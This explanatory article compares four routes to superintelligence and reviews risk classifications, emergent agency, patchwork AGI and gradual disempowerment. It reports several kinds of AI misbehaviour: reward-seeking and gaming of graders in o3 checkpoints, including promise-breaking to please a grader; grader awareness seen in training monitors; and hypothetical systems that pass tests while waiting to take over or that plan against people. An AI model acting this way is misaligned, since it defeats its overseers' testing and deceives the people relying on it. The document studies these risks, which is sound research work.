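# Four routes to superintelligence compared: unplanned emergence, military development, exploitation and collaborative development

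## What are the four routes, and how are they told apart?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human performance in virtually every kind of mental work. Nobody has built it yet, though several companies say they aim to. One way to organise the possibilities is to distinguish four routes by who would build or obtain it, whether they would mean to, and how they would relate to their competitors. Superintelligence could emerge unplanned from ordinary research. States could develop it for military advantage. Someone could seize a system that others built (exploitation). Or several states or companies could build it together under shared rules. This classification has no established theory behind it. The categories overlap, and at least one important case fits none of them well.

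### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the usual reference point below superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses "AGI" for a system that does most cognitive tasks about as well as the median person. It uses "superintelligence" for a system that could outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. These hypothetical experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence to solve the problem for them, and no machine could ever beat them.

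Breadth matters as much as strength in this definition. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, and AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, but neither counts, because each is superhuman in only one domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a less demanding definition, which requires a system to far exceed human beings in virtually all domains but does not mention organisations. A machine could therefore meet Bostrom's definition but not Genewein and colleagues'. Genewein and colleagues, however, treat intelligence as a continuum and do not set a sharp threshold.

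The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), dated 29 September, announced an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". In US government documents, the new phrase may therefore refer to ordinary AI, such as a spam filter. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, an explainer for the news site Defense One, contrasts the president's label with the phrase's original meaning, which researchers still use.

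An AI model is a computer program, usually produced by training on data, that turns inputs into outputs such as text, predictions or decisions. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run a model. Some developers publish their weights, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls a model "open-weight" if anyone on the internet can download its weights. Other developers keep the weights on their own machines and let customers send requests through an interface. This was the most common arrangement in 2025, used for 45 of the year's 95 notable models according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field.

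Alignment means making or modifying an AI so that it has the intended behaviour, goals and values. The Singapore document adds that current work tends to focus on behaviour, which is easier to observe than goals. It uses "control" only for monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. Control matters most where alignment has failed. Loss of control, the outcome that worries safety researchers most, means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their interests.

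Finally, oversight is the ability of people other than the developers to see what is being built, judge it and stop it. They cannot judge or stop a project they do not know about. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, which makes it harder for outside researchers to audit development or check safety claims.

### The four routes

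Unplanned emergence covers superintelligence that arises from research not aimed at producing it. It also covers an earlier and perhaps likelier surprise, in which developers who wanted a tool for one situation end up with a general agent, a system that can pursue goals across many different situations. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Tomasik describes coming to find it plausible that broad AI could emerge from a great deal of work on narrow AI, once people combine the parts in the right way. For example, a firm might connect its purchasing software to its accounting software, then to an engineering assistant, then to a planning tool, each time for an ordinary commercial reason. Eventually the combined system could carry out months-long projects, an ability no one at the firm set out to create.

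On the military route, states lead or drive the work because they want a security advantage over other states. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) quotes a recommendation that the US Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, a reference to the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The paper adds that, as of January 2025, the proposal had not yet had much influence on US military and industrial policy. Such a programme appeals to states because it could bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that some writers think whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world, and objects that at most one party could win such a race, with no guarantee that it would be the United States.

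Exploitation means gaining control of an advanced system, or of what someone would need to reproduce it, by theft, copying, insider seizure or misuse. It does not mean making money from AI. For example, an employee might copy the weights of an unreleased model and sell them to a group with its own data centre. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) said that hackers commonly get into software projects in progress and modify or steal the source code, and that a programmer, a tester or even a janitor with the right access could sabotage a system before its release.

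In the collaborative route, several states or companies develop superintelligence under shared rules. Five governments might fund one laboratory, own its weights jointly and promise not to train anything comparable at home. Or they might keep separate projects and bind them all to the same limits. *The Manhattan Trap* notes that some advocates of cooperation would go as far as a single international project, while others want a worldwide moratorium. A moratorium takes just as much cooperation, but it is not a route to superintelligence, since its purpose is to stop anyone from building it.

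Four questions separate the routes.

| Route | Did anyone intend the result? | Who controls the system? | How does the developer stand to rivals? | Did the controller get it with the builders' consent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergence | No | Whoever happened to build it, or nobody | Usually ordinary competition | Yes, if anyone controls it |
| Military | Yes | A state, or a company working for one | Adversarial | Usually |
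| Exploitation | The taker meant to have it; the builders may not have meant to make it | A thief, insider or hijacker | The taker lives off another party's work | No |
| Collaborative | Yes | A joint body, or several developers under agreed limits | Bound by shared rules | Yes |

Consent distinguishes exploitation from the other routes, and intention distinguishes unplanned emergence. The military and collaborative routes are harder to tell apart by looking at the laboratory, because both are deliberate and both may have government backing. They differ in their stance towards rivals. An alliance that pools its research to beat another alliance is collaborative among its members but military towards its rival. The question about control is less useful for telling the routes apart and matters more afterwards, when somebody has to decide what the system is for.

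Each of these questions can be hard to answer. Intention comes in degrees. A company may intend to build a more capable product, hope vaguely for AGI, and have no plan for what lies beyond it. Builders may also consent only on paper, for example when a laboratory signs a contract to avoid being taken over by a government that has the legal power to do so.

A company that openly sets out to build superintelligence and sell its services, with no state directing the work, fits no row of the table. It intends the result, controls the system, competes commercially and has stolen nothing. The case is realistic, since Genewein and colleagues describe human-level AGI as a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations. Such a company resembles the unplanned route because its daily work is ordinary product research and the decisive step will probably come without a separate decision to take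 it. It resembles the military route in its fear of coming second. Treating it as close to unplanned emergence is reasonable as long as it is clear that its leaders intended the result.

Other cases fit two routes at once. Suppose an intelligence service copies the weights of a foreign company's best model, and its defence ministry trains the model further for use against that company's home country. This is exploitation because the builders did not consent, and it is also the military route because a state controls the result and wants it for an advantage over a rival. Yampolskiy counted government intelligence agencies among the hackers who get into unfinished projects. Calling the case only "military" would neglect the company's security, which might have prevented the theft, and calling it only "exploitation" would neglect the rivalry that made the theft worth attempting.

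### Classifications that answer other questions

The four routes differ in which institution builds superintelligence. They are easy to confuse with the four technical pathways from AGI to superintelligence that Genewein and colleagues list, which differ in the technique used to get there.

Their scaling pathway continues the current approach with larger models, more data and more compute. They point out that a human-level system, copied millions of times and running much faster than a person, might already amount to superintelligence even if no single copy were any smarter. A paradigm shift would replace the current approach, in which developers train large neural networks to predict data and then tune them, with a new architecture or training method. Genewein and colleagues consider the effects of such a shift nearly impossible to predict. In the multi-agent pathway, many AGI systems form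 a collective that can do what none of its members can, much as a research institute can handle problems that no single researcher could. In recursive improvement, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. That loop might keep accelerating or taper off quickly, and there is no historical precedent for estimating which will happen.

The four pathways can run in parallel and help each other, and any of them could occur on any of the four routes. A company can automate its own research, and so can a defence ministry, a joint international laboratory, or a thief with a stolen model and a big enough data centre. Some pairings are more likely than others. Scaling needs enormous amounts of hardware, which favours large companies and states and would probably stop most thieves. Collectives of agents suit unplanned emergence unusually well because, as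 Genewein and colleagues allow, a superintelligent group might organise itself out of a market in AI services without anyone having designed the whole.

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, asked how an AI system comes to be dangerous. His answer is a grid with two rows for timing, before and after deployment, and four columns for cause: on purpose, by mistake, from the environment, and independently, meaning through changes the system makes to itself. The eight boxes hold very different things:

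- **On purpose:** before deployment, robot soldiers and cyber weapons, as well as sabotage; after it, a hacker who flips one sign in the program's objective, so that a system built to cure cancer tries to cause it.
- **By mistake:** before deployment, bugs and badly specified goals; after it, a command the system misunderstands or the user regrets.
- **From the environment:** before deployment, an AI that arrives complete from an unknown source, such as a signal from space; after it, a cosmic ray that flips a crucial bit in memory.
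- **Independently:** before deployment, a "seed" AI that improves itself and begins to pursue goals of its own; after it, a system that passes every test for years while it waits for a chance to take over.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that combines risks from many earlier classifications, used the grid as its initial framework for sorting risks by cause, partly because the grid was simple and partly because the paper that presented it was the fifth most cited of the papers identified, with 116 citations.

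Yampolskiy's classification cuts across the institutional routes. Theft during development and a weapon that a military builds deliberately both count as purposeful danger before deployment, so exploitation and the military route share a category. Unplanned emergence could fall under design mistakes or self-improvement. A joint international project has no category of its own and would be included only if its system went wrong. This is reasonable because Yampolskiy was classifying failures, and superintelligence by any of the four routes might in principle turn out safe. His categories also overlap, as the routes do. He conceded that most reported problems would fit more than one category, and that the line between before and after deployment becomes very blurry for a system that keeps improving itself.

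Yampolskiy argued that deliberately malevolent AI is the most dangerous kind and the hardest to defend against, because a malicious designer can include every other sort of flaw as well. If so, the military and exploitation routes deserve more concern than their share of current research suggests. His reasoning about severity is sound, but he leaves out how likely each danger is. Every developer makes mistakes, so harm can come from any of the routes without malicious intent.

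Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, come closer to the institutional question. They sort catastrophes by how powerful the AI is, because this gives a rough idea of how much time remains to prepare, and by who or what causes the catastrophe, because this shows where to aim prevention. Their human causes include error, "terror" (hackers, states with AI weapons, doomsday cults), and people who "rationally" accept a small chance of disaster for personal gain. Their example of the last group is owners of large AI companies who put profit before safety, so their scheme includes commercial developers, who fit poorly into the four routes. They also separate out dangers that arise from the interaction of many agents, such as arms races, which regulating any single agent would not prevent.

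Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, classifies scenarios by outcome and distinguishes four long-run results. One superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines strictly as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. Political measures, such as an international treaty, may prevent this even though it remains technically possible. Many interdependent AI systems may form a network that nobody can switch off. Or machines may never reach the human level. The four routes do not correspond one-to-one with these outcomes. A race between states could end with one winner or with several armed states wary of one another, and the theft of a copy might keep the original developer from securing a monopoly.

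### What experts expected in 2011

In January 2011, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants at a conference on machine intelligence held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (*Machine Intelligence Survey*, 2011). They asked participants to estimate the probability that each type of organisation would be the first to develop human-level machine intelligence. They defined this as a system that could substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

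Thirty-five people returned the form, about 41% of those asked. They gave most weight to industry, academia and the military, with no statistically significant difference among the three, and generally less to small groups and open-source projects. Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a large grain of salt". The respondents had selected themselves by coming to such a conference, some had come in groups that presumably shared opinions, and a sample of 35 would reveal only large differences. The poll is best read as a record of how open the question seemed to interested people at the time.

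It looks less open now, at least between companies and universities. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, industry produced 87, academia produced one, and the two collaborated on five. The figures are much less informative about the military, because they come from a hand-picked list of models that stood out for performance, historical importance or citations, and a secret government system would not be on it.

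One participant in the 2011 poll anticipated part of the difficulty, noting that military and government AI draws on industry and academia. Sandberg and Bostrom inferred that states would quickly turn an outside breakthrough into their own project if it seemed strategically valuable. The first developer and the eventual controller would then be different organisations, and a poll about who comes first would identify only the developer. Under "other", participants wrote answers that included the finance industry, "unknown", and the possibility that human-level machine intelligence would be "accidentally produced from a narrow AI project".

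## Could superintelligence emerge without anyone planning it?

It could, but "spontaneous emergence" covers three different events that are not equally plausible. A specialised system might turn itself into a general agent, researchers might build a general agent while believing it to be a narrow tool, or many limited systems might become superintelligent as a group. The case against the first is fairly strong, but it does much less to rule out the other two.

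### Can a narrow system make itself general?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned against letting agent-like behaviour "emerge spontaneously and haphazardly from the implementation of powerful search processes", and suggested that it might be better to create agents on purpose. A search process tries many candidate solutions and keeps those that score well. If the search is powerful enough, the best-scoring candidate may be a plan or program that pursues its own aim.

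Jebari and Lundborg (2019), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that a machine which is not a general agent cannot become one as a by-product of getting better at its task. They take Bostrom to say that it could. Their argument uses a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent needs both beliefs and desires. Beliefs are like a map and desires are like destinations. A more detailed map helps a traveller to arrive, but it doesn't give the traveller somewhere to go. Neither term implies consciousness here. Jebari and Lundborg attribute beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour they can predict better by doing so, including a thermostat.

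In their definition, an agent desires something if it is disposed to take whatever actions it believes are likely to bring that thing about. A desire is "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. For example, a rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because it combines with the belief that there is salad nearby to produce a new, specific desire to eat the salad. In another place, it would produce a different desire. The more productive an agent's desires are, the more general the agent is.

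AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, has very unproductive desires. It plays chess better than any person, but it aims only at a winning arrangement of pieces on a digital board. A machine that wanted to win chess matches, and knew enough about the world, would persuade people to play against it. AlphaZero can derive other desires from its narrower one, such as the desire to move a pawn from d2 to d3. But the desire to move the pawn cannot generate the desire to win the game, let alone a desire to make paper clips.

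Jebari and Lundborg think that derivation always runs this way, from more productive desires to less productive ones, because the world can correct a belief but not a desire. Looking out of the window can confirm a belief that it is raining, but not a wish for rain. New desires must therefore come from desires the agent already has, or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection. Self-improvement gives a machine better beliefs and more skill, so a chess program would still be a chess program after improving itself a thousandfold.

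This account of AlphaZero is convincing, but it is less clear that desires are what keep the machine narrow. If AlphaZero came to believe that more computers would help it reach winning positions, then by Jebari and Lundborg's definition it should be disposed to get more computers. It never does so because it has no beliefs about anything beyond the board. Jebari and Lundborg consider a similar objection, in which a robot lawn mower learns that sticks jam its blades and infers a desire to remove the tree that drops them. They reply that people read far too much into such machines. A robot vacuum cleaner follows rules, such as changing direction when it bumps into something, and does not want a clean room. That is true because of how engineers built vacuum cleaners, and it may not be true of a machine with a broadly stated goal and broad knowledge.

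Critics also reject the claim that an agent can get new desires only from old ones, because a machine could then never acquire its first. A neural network has no aims before a company trains it to play a game such as StarCraft. During training, a procedure called an optimiser adjusts the network's weights based on its results, leaving it with something that works like a desire to win.

Jebari and Lundborg can reply that the optimiser is an outside influence, which their argument allows. That reply depends on where one draws the boundary of the agent. If the agent is only the network, researchers have produced a general agent by accident. The same event becomes a case of a system without general aims developing them by itself if the agent also includes the optimiser. Saying that the network and optimiser made up a general agent from the start does not help, because Bostrom's search processes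 would then have been general agents too, and he would never have made the claim that Jebari and Lundborg reject.

### Goals that nobody chose

The practical question is whether training can give a system broad aims that its developers did not intend. One version of this worry is called mesa-optimisation. A contributor to *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, an online reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, explained it as a search procedure that finds an agent whose goals need not match the search's objective.

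Jebari and Lundborg come close to this when they discuss natural selection, which did after all turn very simple organisms into general agents. They answer that it took billions of years, and that evolutionary methods in computing are slow and inefficient unless researchers steer them. Modern training is a much faster kind of selection. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and the optimiser strengthens whatever scored well. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a fraction π of the attempts, and that those attempts have a mean advantage Ā, meaning how far they score above the average of their group. With each batch of attempts, the behaviour's log-weight (a measure of how strongly the model favours it) grows by

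Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant that depends on the training recipe. A behaviour therefore needs some presence at the start and some advantage in score. It does not need a developer who wants it. With the constant fitted on a single run, a related equation predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79. The equation describes behaviours and says nothing about desires. But working out what earns points, and then doing it, is also a behaviour, and a useful one in almost any training task.

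Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot detect this, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to do what the developers want. Researchers had met a simpler form of this problem when they rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin and it learned to run to the right instead. The two aims led to different behaviour only when the coin was not at the far right.

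To separate the aims, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed by training two copies of it, each on thousands of invented documents such as company style guides, news articles and meeting transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code while the users, or OpenAI's leadership, preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If each copy then writes code the way it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. To check the method, the researchers tried it on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please.

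They then tested saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader, even on trivial matters such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as the users and the leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little over the run.

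A more worrying result came from an honesty test in which the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and finishing the task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time after learning that it rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

This looks a lot like a productive desire. It can lead the model to choose a style of quotation mark or to break a promise, depending on what the model believes about the grader. Jebari and Lundborg attribute desires wherever doing so helps to predict behaviour, and it does so fairly well here, so they could hardly object that the model does not really want anything.

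Højmark and colleagues claim this result only for the kinds of task they tested, all in or near coding, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. Developers also normally add safety training before releasing a model. But there are signs of reward-seeking elsewhere. During the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity detected traces of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues also cite experiments from 2025 in which training on open cheating made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. They doubt that more varied training would remove the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will score well on the new tasks too.

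None of this shows a narrow system becoming general. OpenAI wanted o3 to be broadly capable, but it did not choose the aim that came with that capability. Jebari and Lundborg are still right that a chess program will not start pursuing paper clips. They also take their analysis as good news, because it suggests that people can realistically limit the creation of general agents. That is less reassuring if broad aims can arise as a side effect of ordinary training.

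### Could researchers mistake a general agent for a tool?

Jebari and Lundborg call this "accidental emergence" and illustrate it with an imaginary machine, Iron Ore AI, which is instructed to produce pig iron from iron ore. It knows very little and is not clever, so its makers take it for a specialised system. However, the instruction is highly productive because it doesn't limit where the ore comes from or how the machine gets it. The machine works out that it could make iron more effectively if it were more intelligent, so it improves itself. Later it learns that there is a lot of ore under human settlements and that the most effective way to extract it is to remove the settlements. It also understands that the residents would resist, and starts to plan against them.

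They say the machine is in some respects like a dog, which is a very general agent with limited intelligence. They think the scenario is unlikely because only someone who wanted a general agent would build such a machine, though they leave the full case against it for another time. The answer as it stands is close to circular, because if a supposedly narrow system turns out to be dangerous, one can always say afterwards that its desires were productive all along, when its makers needed a way to tell beforehand.

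Optimism used to be easier to justify because engineers had no use for general systems. *Book Review* (2019), a Slate Star Codex blog essay on Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, pointed out that Google Translate and AlphaGo were different AIs and argued that there was no reason to write one AI that did both jobs. Drexler expected superintelligent abilities to come from many limited services, which would be safer than one general agent. Developers have since moved far in the other direction, after finding that a single model trained on broad data could do many jobs. Genewein and colleagues list recent achievements of leading models, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux operating system.

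A leading company can therefore hardly believe that it is building a thermostat. It can still be wrong about the goal its agent is pursuing, as OpenAI's experiments with o3 show. It can also misjudge how widely a modest-looking tool will affect the world. A contributor to the *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs* discussion imagined a route planner that sends drivers different ways to reduce congestion and learns from their habits and destinations. Each driver still asks only for a route, but the system is now managing the traffic of a whole city. If its designers forgot to count journeys that never finish, it might learn to send drivers down roads with more accidents. It could do this harm without being an agent like the one in the iron-ore story and without plotting against people.

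Users can also turn a tool into something like an agent by how they rely on it. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a system that can only talk becomes an actor as fast as its user stops second-guessing it. A check before launch might show that no single answer can do much harm, but that harm depends on how much the user trusts the system, and the system's own answers will change that trust. Companies also have a reason to reduce human checking, because having a person approve every step is slow and expensive.

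### Superintelligence as a property of a group

A group of AI systems could develop abilities that nobody planned, even if developers have judged each system correctly. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills. In the paper's example, one agent receives a request for a financial report and divides up the work. A second agent searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results into an analysis that none of the agents could have produced alone.

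Tomašev and colleagues suggest that combinations of specialized AI agents will multiply until the network as a whole is generally intelligent, meaning it can do the range of tasks that people can. They expect this mainly for economic reasons. The best single model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper specialists and need ways to connect them. Shared standards that let agents find and call one another, such as the Model Context Protocol, may matter as much as the agents' skills. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains costly, but if the cost falls to nearly nothing, it could become complex faster than anyone builds safeguards for it. It might reach general intelligence gradually, or suddenly when someone introduces a better coordinating agent.

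A patchwork of this kind would reach only the human level. It would get from there to superintelligence by the multi-agent pathway that Genewein and colleagues describe. A fully automated company, for example, might act as a single agent with goals distinct from those of its members. It would have some advantages over a human company. Its members could exchange information very quickly, and an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee, removing much of the need for layers of management. It is less certain that the members would differ enough to be worth combining. Human groups gain a great deal from specialisation, but specialisation among today's AI agents is often superficial, and the gains tend to come from doing many things at once. Copies of one model may also share the same blind spots.

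The patchwork hypothesis has weakened somewhat since 2025. Tomašev and colleagues supported it partly by pointing to the weakness of individual models, most of which could not then complete software tasks that take a person three hours. Individual models have become much stronger since, so a patchwork has less to add, and AGI may well arrive as a single system. The argument from cost still holds, and a collective could still take the further step to superintelligence.

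Jebari and Lundborg's argument barely applies to either case, because no agent in the network has to acquire a broader desire than it started with. The owners want profits, the customers want all sorts of things, and the network breaks these wishes down into narrow tasks. Tomašev and colleagues would still count a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if it hired people for specialised or physical jobs but it alone set the objectives.

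A developer can test a single system before release, but a patchwork of agents may have no clear moment when it becomes superintelligent, and the people who use it may not recognise what it has become. Tomašev and colleagues recommend watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

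An overseer would also find it hard to decide whom to hold responsible. Suppose the financial report is wrong and a pension fund loses money on it. The firm behind the search agent can say its sources were genuine, the firm behind the document reader can say it copied the figures correctly, and the firm behind the coordinating agent can say it relied on the other two. Tomašev and colleagues call this the "problem of many hands". They propose that every agent, and any agent it creates, should carry an unforgeable digital identity tied to a verified legal owner. A tamper-proof log would record what each agent did. An agent would have to put down a deposit before taking on high-stakes work, and would forfeit it for malicious or negligent conduct.

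With such a system, an overseer could find the owner of the agent that made the mistake, which would probably be enough for fraud or carelessness. It would help much less if a superintelligent network emerged, since every owner might have followed every rule and the danger would come from the connections between their agents. It would make most sense to hold whoever runs the marketplace or the coordinating agent responsible, because they can see the connections and slow them down. But Tomašev and colleagues allow that a patchwork could form without a central coordinator. Many owners would then have to share responsibility, and Tomašev and colleagues include legal frameworks for collective responsibility among the things regulators would need to provide. The scheme also depends on keeping agents inside a controlled market, and a business that finds the controls expensive has a reason to work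 outside it.

### Losing influence gradually

If networks like these take over more and more work, people could lose control of their societies without any system seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small, steady improvements in AI could be enough. Other routes carry this danger too, but it is most characteristic of the unplanned route because it could result from a long series of ordinary commercial decisions.

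The argument starts by explaining why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. One reason is that people deliberately steer them through votes, purchases, strikes and boycotts. The other is that these systems cannot run without human labour and thought, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and payment for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. A person in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because many other people work to supply it, and because the buyer has earned money by working too.

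AI that replaces human labour would weaken both parts at once. Wages would dwindle, and so would the spending that makes companies care what people want. Strikes would lose their force. Firms that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to competitors that did not. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another, since companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion.

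Human disempowerment could be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, and may even get richer, while their share of economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. Strong economic growth might hide this loss of influence. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests an earlier stage, in which people compete with teams of humans and AI rather than with AI alone. If these teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from those values while people still do part of it.

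The loss is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Much of the criticism concerns this condition. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that most people might lose power but doubts that everyone would. Even without wages, some people would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. Governments could tax any money that AI systems earned. If researchers had solved alignment, the leaders of a few powerful states and companies would also have truthful AI advisers and would foresee the danger. On this view, an extreme concentration of power among a few people is more likely. The notes put scenarios in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI at about a tenth as likely as such a concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. They also argue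 that a slow problem leaves time to respond. In an online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to end a policy that was starving the voters.

Defenders of the thesis answer that capital is safe only while the state protects it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but that would not help if human labour had no value. They also doubt that formal power guarantees real power. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, yet the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. This example is weaker than it looks, because English kings lost their power through open conflict rather than gradual change. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed before later monarchs learned to give way.

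Another disagreement is about cooperation. In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors said that even if each person had a fully aligned AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve important collective problems, but was not certain of this. The author thought it depends on whether such problems become easier or harder when everyone gets smarter together. Several small states in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat, might find a settlement that human diplomats would miss. Or the AI diplomats might compete to make threats they could not take back, and the less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated deal for fear of a trap. No experiment yet comes close to answering this question, which matters to the critics' case because a small group of leaders can save themselves only if they can cooperate.

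Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out most of what sociologists know about conflict. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, but Jedlička expects some to counteract it, because people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight over it, and different countries would take different paths. The criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and reply that economic pressure would spread into politics and culture. But they give little attention to the possibility that resistance succeeds. Jedlička does not predict a calmer future either, and thinks the most serious disruption might come from the expectation of advanced AI, which means it could begin before anyone has built it.

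## How could ordinary company research reach superintelligence, and what can outsiders see?

A company could reach superintelligence through many small improvements to its models. None would need to be remarkable, because gains in hardware, spending and algorithms multiply one another. Such gradual progress is hard to oversee because there is no obvious point at which to tell the company to stop, although outsiders get many chances to test what it has built. The company may also use its strongest models internally before anyone else can.

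### How small advances multiply

Genewein and colleagues track these gains with a quantity called effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, defines it by comparing an older model with a newer, better one. The growth in effective compute is how many times more compute the older model's developers would have needed to match the newer model with the algorithms they already had, given about three months to adapt to the larger scale. If the newer model used twice the compute, and better algorithms also halved the compute it needed, effective compute grew fourfold.

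Three trends drive the growth. Hardware makers have raised the compute that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Investment in that hardware has grown by about 2.5 times a year for the last decade. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so developers need only a third as much compute as a year earlier to reach the same performance. Genewein and colleagues multiply the three:

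1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

They round this down to 10 to be cautious.

| Source of growth | Each year | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (compute per dollar) | 1.5 times | about 58 times |
| Investment in hardware | 2.5 times | about 9,500 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 3 times | about 59,000 times |
| All three together | 11.25 times | about 32 billion times |
| All three, rounded down | 10 times | 10 billion times |

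Genewein and colleagues point out that after 10-billion-fold growth, the world could run 10 billion copies of an AI system for each one it can run today, which is more than the number of people alive.

Ordinary work adds up most clearly in algorithms, where most of the gain comes from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. If engineers make a dozen independent changes in a year, and each makes training 10% more efficient, efficiency roughly triples, because 1.1 to the twelfth power is about 3.1. Each engineer would have little reason to see their own change as a step towards superintelligence.

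Small errors compound too. By some estimates, the gain from algorithms is six times a year instead of three. Doubling that factor makes the ten-year total about a thousand times larger (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The figure of 10 billion is therefore a rough indication of what a decade of steady trends would bring, and could be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

### What could slow the growth

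Growth in investment is the trend least likely to last. If a company spends $10 billion on hardware this year and multiplies that spending by 2.5 every year, in ten years it would be spending about $95 trillion a year, most of what the world economy now produces annually. Investors would run out of money or become unwilling to spend more long before then.

Even so, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and algorithms alone would cut the cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only the richest laboratories can pay for now. But a world full of cheap systems at today's level would not necessarily contain a superintelligence.

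Physical limits matter more for the largest training runs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a long essay on the consequences of automated research, estimates that these runs can grow roughly another 10,000-fold before they meet limits on electricity and other inputs. Even with enough power, developers might run short of chips or data, or signals might take too long to travel between so many processors. The essay assumes algorithms would improve another 1,000-fold over the same period. Together, these give a ten-million-fold increase in a decade, or about fivefold a year.

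That is a thousand times less than Genewein and colleagues' total, partly because the essay's figure covers the training of one model and theirs covers all the compute in the world. It is still a great deal. GPT-4 used between 100,000 and a million times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, which OpenAI released about four years earlier. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that meant almost nothing, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about law and science.

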